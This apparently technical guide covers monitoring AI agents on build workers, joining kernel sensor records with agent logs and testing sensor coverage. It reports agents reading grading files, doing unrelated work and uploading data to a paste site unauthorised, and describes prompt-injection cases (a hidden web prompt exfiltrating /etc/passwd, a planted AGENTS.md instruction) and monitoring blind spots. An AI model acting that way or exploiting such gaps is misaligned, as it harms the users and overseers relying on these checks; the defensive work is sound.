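In the new design, the sensor identifies the local workload as it captures the connection. It reads an identity certificate on a virtual machine, and on a container host it looks up the local address in a table that the container software fills. Some containers share one IPv4 address, so the table identifies them by address and port together.

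Each record then shows that a workload owned an address from one time to another. FlowCollector's servers share these ranges and use them to identify the remote end of other connections:

| Address | Workload | Known period of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 10.42.7.23 | `job-9017` | 03:18:40–03:24:10 |
| 10.42.7.23 | `job-9022` | 03:24:35–03:31:02 |

In this invented case, a connection that started at 03:24:41 belongs to `job-9022`, even if nobody reported the change of owner. A connection that started at 03:24:20 falls in neither range, so FlowCollector would try again later and, if that failed, leave it without an owner. FlowCollector now holds records for only one minute, to let the other end's records arrive. Netflix still uses Sonar for load balancers, on which it cannot install a sensor, because their addresses seldom change owners.

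Netflix tested both methods on Zuul, the gateway for traffic entering its cloud, whose real dependencies it could read from the routing settings. About 40% of the dependencies in Zuul's connection records were wrong under the old method, while Netflix found no errors in two weeks with the new one. The test covered only one service, and comparing the records with a list of dependencies could miss a connection attributed to the wrong service if that service was also on the list.

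Netflix accepts that a small share of connections will have no identified owner because it considers a wrong owner worse than a missing one. A company looking for AI agents should still investigate connections without an owner, since an intruder may have caused the owner to be missing.

Connections can pass through intermediaries even when their owners are identified correctly. For its map of services, Netflix combines the incoming and outgoing connections of load balancers, gateways and proxies to work out which applications communicate. InfoQ's *How Netflix Scaled Its Real-Time Service Map* (2026) reports that Netflix first groups the records into five-minute windows. Jain and colleagues do not give an error rate for this step or explain how Netflix separates callers that use the same intermediary.

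Grouping a build-worker proxy's connections into five-minute totals could link projects to services they never contacted. If one project contacted a model API and another contacted a package registry in the same five minutes, the totals would not show which project contacted which service. To identify the job that called the model, the company has to keep a record of each connection, including the ports on both sides of the proxy.

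## Agents' own logs and work done inside one process

A record of each connection lets the company find the job that called the model. If that job runs an approved coding agent, the call is normal, and the analyst has to decide whether the agent's other connections served its task. Unlike the sensor, the agent's own log records the task. It also records the tools the agent chose, but usually not what those tools did once they were running.

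### One command in two records

Suppose an approved agent on build-07 is assigned to review a change to a project's dependencies. At 04:10:02, it runs a script from the repository.

| | Agent's log | Sensor on build-07 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Review the dependency changes" | Not recorded |
| Action | `python3 tools/check_deps.py`, finished after 6.2 seconds | A shell, Python and four other processes |
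| Files | Not recorded | The project's package list and a cloud credential file |
| Connections | Not recorded | A package registry and 203.0.113.88 |
| Result | "All versions are current" | Exit code 0 |

The agent's log looks harmless, and the sensor's record is ambiguous because many build scripts read credentials and contact several services. The analyst needs both records to see that a dependency review involved a cloud credential it should not have needed. The analyst still can't tell whether the agent intended this or the script did it without the agent's knowledge, but knows which script to read.

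Monitoring tools that cover only one side have the same gaps. *Prempti* checks the tool calls an agent declares. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) acknowledges that if an agent compiles and runs a malicious program, the tool detects both commands but not what the program does. On the other side, the security company Sophos reports that its Windows sensor cannot distinguish some agent activity from ordinary work, or in some cases from an intruder's activity.

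For *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Codex in an isolated virtual machine and recorded the system calls and network traffic of every process it started. The agent attempted 77 tasks three times with each of several models. Even among the tasks for which all three runs passed the tests, 18% involved activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent read the files used for grading. In a separate security test, fixed rules for system calls detected four of five categories of attack and raised no alert in 50 harmless runs. This is encouraging, but 50 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 6%.

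Even complete records may not settle whether a connection was acceptable. Bühler and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the correct data on its machine but uploaded it to a public paste site to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. The upload served the task in a sense, but nobody had authorised it.

Sysdig, which sells security monitoring, reports an early figure of about seven processes visible in the kernel for each action an agent logs, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. The figure comes from a product announcement that gives no sample size or method. It is plausible as an average, but reading a file may take one process and building a program may take hundreds.

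Sysdig's chief technology officer also argues that a disagreement between the two records is itself a detection, but "disagreement" needs a careful definition. If one process in seven matched the logged command, a rule that flagged every unlogged process would raise about six false alarms per action. A better rule would flag a process that descends from the agent but not from any of its logged commands.

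### What Claude Code and Claude Cowork export

OpenTelemetry is an open format for logs, measurements and traces. Each step in a trace is called a span. Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two of Anthropic's agents, can export their activity in this format. Cowork runs in the desktop app and works with files and office services. Claude Code is more relevant to automation workers.

Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* lists more than two dozen kinds of event for Claude Code, and Anthropic lists six for Cowork. Neither product exports anything to the company until an administrator or user configures the export.

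| Events | What they record | Exported by |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt`, `assistant_response` | Length of the request or answer, and optionally its text | Both |
| `api_request`, `api_error` | Model, duration and any errors, with tokens and cost for successful requests | Both |
| `tool_decision` | Whether the agent could use a tool, and who or what decided | Both |
| `tool_result` | Tool, success and duration, and optionally the command and its arguments | Both |
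| `mcp_server_connection` | Connections to servers that provide extra tools | Claude Code |
| `subagent_completed` | Type of sub-agent, run time and number of tool calls | Claude Code |
| Plugin, hook and permission events | Extensions in use, and changes to what the agent may do | Claude Code |

Claude Code can also export totals, such as tokens, costs and commits, and has a trace export that is still in beta.

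Several exported fields could help to join an event to a process on build-07.

| Field | What it can link | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| `session.id` and `prompt.id` | Events from one session or one request | The sensor does not normally record either |
| `tool_use_id` | The decision, the result and data from hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at set points | The company has to write the hook |
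| End time and `duration_ms` | A tool call and processes that started during it | Tool calls can overlap |
| `full_command` | A tool call and the shell's command line | Off by default, and can contain secrets |
| `TRACEPARENT` | A tool call and all the processes it started | Requires trace export |
| `process.owner` (Cowork) | A session and an operating-system user | The same for all jobs that share a user |

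`TRACEPARENT` is the best of these. It is an environment variable that contains the identifier of the current tool call's span, and Claude Code passes it to the shells it starts. A sensor that already copies job markers from a step's first shell can also copy this value from the tool's first shell. The company can then match a process to a tool call without comparing times or command text.

By default, Claude Code does not set the variable if the company routes model requests through its own proxy, because some proxies reject the related request header. The company can turn it back on with a separate setting. Claude Code also sets the variable only for shell commands. It sends model requests and calls to remote tool servers from its own process, so the sensor attributes both to Claude Code. These requests can contain the same kind of identifier, but only the receiving service or a decrypting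 proxy can log it.

Without trace export, the analyst can subtract `duration_ms` from a tool call's end time to get its start time, then look for a shell below Claude Code in the process tree that started between those times with the same command. This method fails when the agent runs the same command twice at once. The `tool_result` event appears only when a tool finishes, so a job that stops abruptly may have processes in the sensor's log with no corresponding event.

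Anthropic notes that Claude Code's events do not name the machine by default, and that sessions using a direct API key contain no user account. The build system should therefore put the worker's name and the job number in `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES`, a variable whose values Claude Code adds to its events. A repository's settings file can also turn off an export, unless the administrator's settings or the environment that starts Claude Code already set it. This matters on a build worker because a stranger may have written the repository.

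Elastic's security team collects both exports. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* explains that tool details arrive as JSON text, which the team splits into separate fields so that analysts can search for a particular command. Niemi also writes that Cowork includes full details automatically. Anthropic says that current versions send only metadata unless the company using Cowork turns content on, although some older versions send content.

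### AgentSight: reading the model traffic on the worker

An unapproved agent will not export its log to the company, and an agent under an intruder's control may export a false one. AgentSight, which Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, released as open-source software, does not use the agent's log at all. It works in four steps:

1. It attaches eBPF programs to the functions that encrypt and decrypt data in libraries such as OpenSSL. These programs copy the prompts and responses in readable form, and AgentSight reassembles answers that arrive in pieces.
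2. It records process starts, opened files and connections in the kernel. To limit the volume, it keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.
3. It links each model response to later events using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and whether a filename, web address or command from the response appears in the event.
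4. It gives the joined record to a second model, which looks for suspicious activity and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases, only one of which was an attack. In that case, a coding agent had to build a C project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send `/etc/passwd`, the list of the machine's user accounts, to a collection server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence.

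The other two cases concerned performance. A research agent kept repeating a failed web search, and the second model detected the loop. Six coding agents working together produced 3,153 events after merging, and these showed that some agents were waiting for others to release files.

These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many harmless runs the second model would flag, so a company cannot calculate a likelihood ratio. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written. Bühler and colleagues warn that such text can mislead models that judge an agent's actions, so their own tool uses fixed rules.

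Like any sensor that reads data in an encryption library, AgentSight misses agents that contain their own encryption code. It also misses unencrypted calls to a local model.

### AgentLoupe: labels that stay with files

If an agent schedules work for later, AgentSight cannot link that work to the agent. For example, an agent could write a script and add it to cron, the Linux service that runs scheduled commands. When cron starts the script an hour later, the new process does not descend from the agent, and it starts far outside the half-second window. The same break in lineage occurred in the cryptocurrency-mining attack, where the machine's scheduler started the malware.

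Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this by attaching a label to each interaction with a model and keeping the labels in the kernel. Like AgentSight, AgentLoupe reads prompts from the encryption library. It recognises them by keywords and gives each independent prompt a new number. The number then spreads by a few rules:

- a new process inherits its parent's label;
- a file receives the label of the process that writes to it;
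- a process that opens or executes the file receives the file's label;
- a socket stores the label of the process that sends data, and the process that receives the data takes it over.

In the cron example, the script keeps the label after the agent exits. The shell that runs the script receives the label, and so does the shell's connection. An analyst can therefore trace the connection back to the prompt that led to it, even though no parent process links the two.

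If labels spread without limit, much of the machine would soon be labeled. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label for each independent prompt and stores only a reference to the earlier one. It also blocks labels from other sessions and prevents older labels from replacing newer ones, but it logs these blocked attempts so analysts can still see the connection.

Bao and colleagues tested the cron attack and a second case in which one session wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance. A later session followed the instruction when a user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the result to its source in both cases. The researchers conclude that AgentSight could not have made these links, which follows from its design, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work.

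They did measure the slowdown from both tools, using tasks similar to those in the original AgentSight test.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

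Zheng and colleagues report an average of 2.9% from three runs per task, and Bao and colleagues used five runs. Both run counts are small for tasks whose length depends on how quickly a model answers. The compilation result is the most relevant to build workers. In that test, the labels accounted for nearly all of the time AgentLoupe added, and with labels turned off it added no measurable time.

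The larger uncertainty is how often the labels are wrong, which Bao and colleagues have not measured. Build workers look like a hard case. If an agent edits one source file, the compiler that opens it receives the label, and so do the compiled program and every test that runs it. That is reasonable within one job, but if jobs on a persistent worker share a package cache, a label could spread from one job's files to another job's processes. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also tracks links between processes and files in the kernel, and any method of this kind needs a limit on how far those links extend.

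### When a missing link is better than a wrong one

In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) are more cautious about joining the two records. Like Netflix, they prefer a missing link to a wrong one, because a wrong link could attribute one agent's actions to another. Joining the records by time is especially risky when agents run concurrently or start commands through other programs.

Their tool searches a limited period for processes whose program and command line match a logged command. It creates a link only if exactly one process matches, and marks the link as inferred. If two agents run `npm test` at the same moment, it links neither command to a process.

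In deliberately difficult tests, the tool correctly made no attribution when it found several candidate processes. But if the right process was missing from its records, a wrong one could be the only candidate left. This is a real risk with the tool's portable sensor, which works by polling and can miss short-lived processes. The sensor also increased running times by 62% to 409% in three tests. A company could apply the same rule to events from a faster sensor that records every process as it starts.

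### Many workflows in one process

All these methods need a process that belongs to one job. Airflow provides this for standard Python tasks, but some workflow engines run many workflows inside one long-lived process.

Suppose a Node.js process on a worker runs 40 workflows for different teams. The sensor correctly attributes every connection to that process and its container and image, but the analyst still cannot tell which workflow opened the connection. The thread ID does not help because the workflows take turns on one thread, with one running while others wait for network replies. The process may also reuse an open connection for several workflows, in which case the connection does not belong to any one of them.

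The process's expected behaviour also becomes less useful for detecting agents. If each of the 40 workflows normally contacts five destinations that no other workflow uses, the process as a whole contacts 200. An agent in one workflow could contact any of the other 195 without appearing unusual.

Reading the model traffic does not solve this. If each workflow has an agent that receives a model response every 10 seconds, an average of about two responses for other workflows will arrive in any half-second window. If the timing is random, the right response will be the only one in the window about 14% of the time. AgentLoupe attaches its label to a thread and an encrypted connection, so workflows that take turns on one thread could probably receive each other's labels. Bao and colleagues do not report testing this.

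The same problem exists on a smaller scale within a single agent. Wong and Chen note that a sub-agent, which handles part of a task for another agent, may share its parent's process. In that case, the agent's log can be more precise than the sensor. Recent versions of Claude Code record an identifier for the sub-agent behind many events, but Anthropic says it is absent for "teammates" that run in the same process.

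A company with a shared workflow process has four main remedies.

| Remedy | What the company can separate | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process per job | Connections, files and child processes | Start-up time and memory | Jobs may still share a user and credentials |
| One container per job | The same, often with a separate address and service account | More start-up time and memory | Containers share a kernel |
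| Application traces | Requests, even on a shared connection | Changes to the engine, and storage | Code in the process can omit or falsify them |
| One credential per job | Requests at services that log the credential | Issuing credentials and changing older services | Code in the process may reach another job's credential |

How much a separate process slows a workflow depends mostly on how long the workflow runs. If a process takes half a second to start, a workflow that needs 0.2 seconds will take 3.5 times as long, while one that runs for ten minutes will hardly change. Separate processes also cannot share open connections or data in memory, so the company may need more machines.

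A version with less overhead keeps a group of processes running and gives each of them only one job at a time. The sensor can then match a connection to a job by the process and the job's start and end times. If a job leaves work running in the background, the sensor would attribute that work's connections to the next job, so the engine should restart the process after any job that runs untrusted code.

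With application traces, the engine gives each workflow an identifier and logs it with every outgoing request. It should also log the local port so the company can match the request to the sensor's record. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes an audit entry that links an agent's session, its plan, the tool call and a capability token (a credential that permits only certain actions). Such an entry would combine a trace with a credential for each job, but the proposal is not a tested system.

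Traces and separate credentials are probably enough if the company wrote all the workflows and mainly wants to find mistakes. They are much weaker against an intruder, because hostile code in the shared process may be able to change the identifier or use another workflow's credential. Workflows that run agents or strangers' code should each run in at least their own process, and preferably their own container. The other workflows can continue to share a process.

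### The privacy of prompts and decrypted traffic

To join these records, a company may have to store far more than connection logs. Prompts on a worker may contain source code, messages from developers or rows from a customer's dataset. The decrypted traffic also contains the credentials for the model API. An intruder who got into this store would find much of the company's confidential information in one place. Employees may also reasonably object to the company monitoring their messages to an agent.

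The usual reply is that a company can remove sensitive text and limit who sees the rest. Justin D'Souza, who heads the company behind the monitoring tool Agent Beacon, makes this argument in an interview with Help Net Security. He says security teams need to see what agents do to prevent serious losses, but developers must be able to trust how their company uses the data. He plans to add controls that redact prompts and limit which groups of users can see them. For now, Beacon records full telemetry by default, but it has settings that omit or redact prompt text.

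Anthropic's defaults are stricter. Claude Code exports a prompt's length but not its text, and leaves out tool arguments. But metadata can be sensitive too. Cowork's events include the paths of connected folders even when a company turns off all content, and a folder name can reveal a client or a medical condition.

Redaction also makes some joins harder, because AgentSight's text matching needs the content of the model's response and matching by `full_command` needs the command. This is another reason to prefer `TRACEPARENT`, which links a process to a tool call without using any text. A company could keep identifiers, times and tool names for every run, and store prompts separately for a short period, with access only for people investigating an alert.

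Claude Code can write complete model requests and responses to files on the machine. On build-07, where every job runs as the Linux user `builder`, a later job might be able to read them. AgentSight and AgentLoupe pass their joined records to another model for analysis. If an outside provider runs that model, the company sends its decrypted prompts to an additional recipient. The company can avoid this by running the model itself.

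## What the telemetry misses and how to test it

Two logs can be joined only if both contain the relevant record. If the sensor on build-07 has no record of a connection to an internal database, either no process opened one or the sensor missed it. An analyst can tell which only if the company also records how well the sensor was working at the time.

| Record | Minimum fields | Join key | What the company cannot answer without it |
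|---|---|---|---|
| Process start and exit | Host, boot, process number, start and exit times, parent's key, program path and hash, command line, working directory, control group, job | Process key | What started the process, and for which job |
| Connection open and close | Protocol, both addresses and ports, network namespace, times, result, bytes sent and received, process key | Process key on the worker; addresses, ports and time elsewhere | Which process opened a connection that the firewall logged |
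| Name lookup | Name, returned addresses, time, process key | Process key and address | Which of several services at a shared address the process contacted |
| Container start | Container identifier, control group, pod UID, image digest and its kind, mounts, start time | Container identifier | Whether earlier runs of the same image made the same connections |
| Identity issue and use | Credential's identifier, pod or job that received it, issue and expiry times, time and type of each request | Credential's identifier and pod UID | Whose credential a request carried |
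| Sensor health | Sensor start time and version, active hooks, events received and lost, clock offset, time of last upload, sequence number | Host, boot and time | Whether a missing record means that nothing happened |

The process key combines host, boot, process number and start time. The sensor can supply most of the table, but only the receiving service can log how a job used its credential.

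The result field for connections is easy to overlook, but without it a refused connection looks the same as a successful one. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* that the kernel or a security module may still deny an operation that was recorded at its start.

### Full event buffers

On a busy worker, the most likely cause of missing events is a full buffer. The sensor's kernel program writes events to this buffer, a fixed area of memory, and the rest of the sensor reads them from there. If events arrive faster than the sensor can process them, the buffer fills and new events are lost.

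The queue between Tetragon's kernel buffer and its main program has a documented default size of 65,535 events. If a parallel build produced 20,000 more events a second than Tetragon could process, the queue would fill in just over three seconds.

Falco's documentation gives some event rates from its users but warns against relying on them too heavily. Fewer than 1,000 kernel events per second per processor are usually no problem, while more than 3,000 are likely to be difficult. One user reported heavy event losses on a machine that produced over 21 million events a second, and was told that Falco could not handle this yet.

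The Falco project considers a loss of 1–2% of events acceptable on a company's busiest servers. That may be fine for general monitoring, but the loss could be concentrated in one serious gap. If events arrived at a steady rate, a sensor could miss every event for 14 minutes and still lose only 1% of the day's total. On a build worker, the losses would probably occur during the largest builds, when many processes start and the analyst most needs the records.

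Losing a connection event removes one connection from the log, but losing a process-creation event can break the link between a job and everything that the process starts later. Falco counts these two kinds of loss separately. Tetragon counts losses by where they occur, with one counter for events that the kernel program failed to send and another for events lost from the queue. A company should collect both Tetragon counters, because neither includes the other's losses.

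A larger buffer helps with short bursts, but not if the event rate stays too high. Recording fewer kinds of event helps in both cases. Falco suggests starting with process events alone, checking for losses, and then adding other kinds such as connections and opened files. If the sensor still loses events when it records only process events and the buffer has been adjusted, it may not suit that machine.

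The company also has to decide what should happen when events are lost. The documentation for Falco 0.33 lists four responses: ignore the loss, log it, raise an alert or exit. Exiting makes sense only if the build system then stops the job, since otherwise the job keeps running and Falco records none of its later activity.

### Published measurements of overhead and loss

Published overhead figures for the same sensor can differ enormously. *Tetragon 1.0* (Graf) reports low overheads in benchmarks from Isovalent, the company that created Tetragon. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) reports very high overheads for Tetragon and other sensors configured to record most of the system calls in its tests, including reads and writes. It measures overhead as the sensor's processor time divided by the workload's.

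| Sensor and source | Workload | Hardware | Overhead | Events lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetragon, process starts and exits (Graf) | Linux kernel build, 2,600 events a second | – | 1.68%, or 2.46% when writing events to disk | – |
| Tetragon, checks on new connections (Graf) | Opening connections at a very high rate | – | 5.88% fewer connections a second | – |
| Tetragon, system calls (Sekar and colleagues) | Simulated mail server that creates and deletes files | 12-core Intel i7-12700, 16 GB of memory | 694% | About 90% |
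| Tracee, system calls (Sekar and colleagues) | Same | Same | 270% | About 90% |
| Sysdig, system calls (Sekar and colleagues) | Same | Same | 65% | About 60% |
| eAudit, system calls (Sekar and colleagues) | Same | Same | 4% | None |
| eAudit, system calls (Houssel and colleagues) | 50,000 web connections | Virtual machine on a 24-core host | 5.9% | None |

Most of the difference between Tetragon's results probably comes from what it recorded. Programs read and write data far more often than they start processes or open connections. Sekar and colleagues also suggest that Tetragon's developers may not have intended it for continuous system-call logging. A company that records only what attribution requires should therefore get results closer to Graf's. But his 5.88% is for checking connections against a filter, while attribution requires a record of every connection, which he says adds more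 overhead.

Sekar and colleagues developed eAudit, so they had an interest in showing that it outperformed the alternatives. Their claim is more credible because Houssel and colleagues also found that eAudit lost no events in any of their three workloads. In the same tests, the four tools that built graphs of related events lost 90–100% of events in most workloads.

For a build worker, the most relevant test by Sekar and colleagues is compiling the Linux kernel. Sysdig lost almost no events, whereas Tetragon and Tracee lost a significant share. In tests on a two-core machine, the standard Linux audit system lost no events but made one workload about five times slower and another about eight times slower, which few development teams would accept.

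A company can reduce the overhead by monitoring only the containers that run jobs. Houssel and colleagues tested this by monitoring one of two identical containers, each of which started 50,000 short programs. Attaching the sensor's program to that container's control group added 0.45% to processor time, compared with 1.66% for recording both containers and discarding the unwanted events later. But the narrower sensor would miss the container daemon and any shared proxy on the host.

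### Merging, sampling and export filters

Sensors also leave out some events deliberately. *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking* proposes detecting and suppressing redundant events inside the kernel, and Graf describes Tetragon as filtering out repetitive ones. This saves a lot of storage, but it can remove the record of which process made a connection. If a sensor merged connections by destination alone, 200 connections from npm and one from `sync.py` to the same package registry could become a single record. Any merged record should cover only one process and include the number of connections and the times of the first and last.

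Sampling can miss an agent that makes few connections. If a log keeps one connection in ten at random, an agent that makes five connections has a 59% chance of not appearing in it. Cloud flow logs may sample packets or combine several minutes of traffic, so a company should check these settings before it uses the logs to look for gaps in the sensor's record.

Sometimes the sensor records an event but never exports it. Elastic's *Cilium Tetragon* recommends checking Tetragon's lists of allowed and denied exports if expected events do not appear in the central log. The loss counters would not show this problem because Tetragon would be filtering the events as configured.

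### Late starts, clock errors and deleted workers

A sensor that starts after the job misses the job's first processes and connections. On GitHub-hosted runners, StepSecurity tells customers to add its sensor as the first step of each job. GitHub starts any service containers, such as a test database, before that step, so the sensor can miss their early connections. On self-hosted virtual machines, the company can include the sensor in the machine's image and start it before the runner software.

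For Kubernetes, StepSecurity uses a DaemonSet, which runs a copy of the sensor's pod on each machine. On a new machine, a job's pod may start before the sensor is ready. Keeping jobs off the machine until the sensor sends its first health record can prevent this.

Clock errors cause more problems when analysts match records by time alone than when both records contain the same addresses and ports, because a worker seldom reuses the same combination within a few seconds. The sensor can also introduce an error when it converts eBPF timestamps, which often measure time since the machine started, to ordinary time. If it calculates the offset only once and the worker then corrects its clock by four seconds, every later record will be four seconds out. The sensor should store both times and regularly log the difference.

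Ephemeral workers can also be deleted before the sensor uploads its last records. If the sensor uploads every 30 seconds, deleting a worker without a final upload would lose an average of 15 seconds of records. For a two-minute job, that is one-eighth of the record, including the job's last commands. The build system should therefore wait for the central log to confirm the final upload before it deletes the worker, with a time limit so that a network fault does not keep workers running indefinitely.

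The company's own firewall can block uploads too. StepSecurity's sensor needs access to three addresses, including separate ones for general telemetry and for raw process and file events. If the firewall allows the telemetry address but blocks the one for raw events, the company could receive connection records without the full process history.

### Platforms without a host sensor

A company cannot install a kernel sensor on every platform. StepSecurity supports AWS CodeBuild jobs that run on virtual machines, but not those that run on Lambda. On virtual machines, it requires a particular kernel version and "privileged" mode, which also gives the job's own code more control over the machine. A company that runs code from strangers may reasonably decide that better records aren't worth that risk.

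For serverless containers, where customers have no access to the host, Houssel and colleagues say that ptrace is the only capture method left. This Linux feature lets one process follow another's system calls. It is slow and does not show network packets, so it is probably best for short investigations.

| Platform | Substitutes | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Serverless functions | A separate identity for each function, a logging proxy in its environment, and the provider's audit log | Which process made a request, if the function starts several |
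| Managed containers | One job per container with its own address, flow logs, and a launcher that logs the commands it starts | Which programs those commands started |
| Hosted workflow service | A proxy credential for each job and the service's job log | Which process or script in the job made a request |

Running one job per container helps most, because the address in the flow log then identifies the job, though not the process. If the job has a narrow task, such as converting one dataset, an unexpected connection may be enough to justify an investigation.

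Coverage can also vary between platforms that StepSecurity supports. For example, it records file writes on ephemeral self-hosted Linux workers but not on persistent ones. A detection rule that needs those records could work on the ephemeral workers but never raise an alert on the persistent ones.

### Events the sensor does not watch

A sensor records only the operations that its hooks cover. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) applied Falco's default rules to recorded agent sessions. The recordings covered operations such as starting programs, opening files and making connections, but not cloud requests, Kubernetes audit events or the loading of kernel modules, so the study had to leave out the rules that needed the missing data. A company with the same recordings could not conclude from the absence of alerts from those rules that the activity they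 detect had not happened.

A hook may also stop working without an obvious error. Fournier's *Hardening eBPF for runtime security* describes hooks that silently failed and programs that worked on one kernel but broke on another. Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) adds that in very rare cases the kernel does not run a sensor's program when it should. Loss counters may not reveal either problem, because the sensor cannot count an event that never reached it.

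### When an intruder controls the worker

An intruder with administrator rights on a worker can tamper with the sensor and any records still on the machine. The company should therefore check anything the sensor logs after the intruder gains those rights against evidence from outside the machine.

Records that have already left the worker are much safer. Sekar and colleagues measured how many records were still in memory at a random moment. On the two-core machine, Sysdig and the Linux audit system averaged between about 52,000 and 88,000, depending on the workload. In later tests, eAudit averaged 426 on a single-core workload and 1,007 on a 12-core one. It writes important events, such as program starts, first, and by default keeps no event in its first buffer for more than about 16 milliseconds.

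These numbers cover only the time until a record reaches the disk. The company still has to send the record to another machine. Slack's *syscall auditing at scale* describes sending records immediately, which also gives Slack forensic data stored off the host. The sensor's credential for the central log should let it add records but not change or delete them.

Firewall logs provide an independent check on the sensor because they come from a separate device. Each day, the company can calculate the share of a worker's firewall connections that have no match in the sensor's log. If that share is normally about 2% and rises to 40% on one worker, something is wrong with the sensor, the joins or the worker itself. The comparison should leave out connections between processes on the same machine, because the firewall cannot confirm them.

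The company also needs an alert for workers that stop sending records in the middle of a job. An ephemeral worker also stops sending records when its job ends, so the alert has to use the build system's list of running jobs. For example, the central log could raise an alert when a running job's worker has sent no health record for 30 seconds. If harmless network faults caused this in 0.1% of the example company's 20,000 daily jobs, analysts would get 20 false alarms a day. Retrying and grouping alerts from the same network fault should reduce that number.

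Sequence numbers help find shorter gaps. A developer's question in *EndpointSecurity and events dropping* refers to the sequence numbers in Apple's Endpoint Security messages, which let a monitoring program detect dropped events. A company can add similar numbers to its uploads. If record 8,114 follows record 8,110, three records are missing, whatever the cause.

For jobs with access to important secrets, the company could withhold credentials until the sensor reports that it is working. This would prevent an unmonitored job from starting with those secrets, but a monitoring outage would also stop deployments. The requirement is probably worthwhile for production releases and excessive for ordinary tests.

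### A test with planted connections

The best way to measure these problems is to make harmless connections whose owners the company already knows. The test has four steps:

1. A small program on the worker connects to a test server that the company controls. It sends a unique number, its job number, its process key and its source port.
2. The server logs this information, which remains available even if the worker is deleted.
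3. After the normal upload delay, the company looks for each connection in the sensor's central log.
4. It compares the process in the sensor's record with the process that actually made the connection.

Suppose the company plants 1,000 connections and gets these results:

| Result | Connections | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by the sensor | 970 | 97% of those planted |
| Tied to a process | 950 | 97.9% of those recorded |
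| Tied to the right process | 931 | 98% of those tied to a process |
| Correct from end to end | 931 | 93.1% of those planted |

The 98% accuracy is correct but could be misleading, because it excludes the 50 connections that had no record or no process. The company should report all the rates and examine the failures separately, since they have different causes.

The 30 missing connections may be absent because buffers filled up, hooks failed or export filters removed them. A full buffer is less likely if the sensor's loss counters stayed at zero. The 20 connections recorded without a process may belong to programs that exited before the sensor looked up their details. The 19 attributed to the wrong process, which make alerts less reliable than the other errors do, could result from a reused process ID or a proxy.

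Houssel and colleagues used a related method to measure losses: they generated a known number of events and compared it with the number in the log. That would have found the 30 missing connections here but not the 19 wrong owners, because it only checks how many events were logged.

An overall rate can also hide the conditions in which the sensor performs badly. In this invented breakdown of the same 1,000 connections, half lasted 30 seconds and half lasted 50 milliseconds:

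| Connection length and load | Planted | Recorded | Tied to a process | Right process | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, quiet worker | 250 | 250 | 250 | 249 | 99.6% |
| 50 milliseconds, quiet worker | 250 | 249 | 246 | 243 | 97.2% |
| 30 seconds, busy worker | 250 | 243 | 242 | 239 | 95.6% |
| 50 milliseconds, busy worker | 250 | 228 | 212 | 200 | 80.0% |

An agent that runs short commands during a large build would be in the last group. One in five of its connections would have no record, no owner or the wrong owner, even though the sensor is right 93.1% of the time overall.

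Load needs particular attention because Falco, for example, uses more resources as programs make more system calls. A test on an idle machine is a poor guide to performance on a worker that is compiling a large project. The company should run its own heaviest jobs as the load, and repeat the test for TCP and UDP, IPv4 and IPv6, and connections from inside containers. Connections through a proxy should be attributed to the job that made the request, not to the proxy process.

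The planted connections should be spread over several days, since losses tend to occur in bursts. With 19 errors among 950 attributed connections, the true error rate is likely to be between about 1.3% and 3.1%, provided the errors are independent. If all 19 happened in the same few seconds, the range would be much wider. Rare faults need larger tests, because a sensor that recorded all 1,000 connections could still miss up to about 0.3% in the long run.

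Planting a connection at the start and end of every job would provide a routine check. If the first is often missing, the sensor is probably starting late. If the second is often missing, the worker may be disappearing before the final upload. The company should label these connections so that they do not become part of a job's normal history, and repeat the full test whenever it updates the kernel or the sensor.

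## Baselines for workers and two incidents that test them

Planted connections show whether the sensor's records are complete and correctly attributed. To find unusual connections in those records, the company needs a baseline, a record of the connections each kind of job normally makes. A list of approved destinations is not enough on build-07 because the project's own tests call the same model API as `sync.py`.

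### Choosing what to compare

Five fields can describe the context of a connection: the job definition, the image digest, the program, its parent program and the service identity. The simplest design, which joins all five into one key and keeps a list of destinations for each key, mishandles programs that have never run before. Such a program would get a new key with an empty list, so `sync.py` would start a learning period when it should trigger an alert.

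It is better to split the fields into two groups. The job definition and the image digest determine which earlier runs are comparable. The program, its parent, the service identity and the destination form a pattern, and the company counts how many comparable runs contained each pattern. If Python has never contacted the model API from below an npm installation in 1,500 comparable runs, that absence is useful evidence. In outline:

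```
group   = job definition + image digest
pattern = program + parent + service identity + destination

when a connection with pattern x opens in a run of group g:
    n = finished runs of g
    c = finished runs of g that contained x
    b = share of the job's runs on earlier images that contained x
    share = (c + m × b) / (n + m)
    if the job is still in its learning period:
        store x for review
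    else if share < threshold:
        raise an alert

when a run ends and has no unresolved alert:
    add the run and its patterns to the counts

every night:
    retire patterns that the job has stopped using
```

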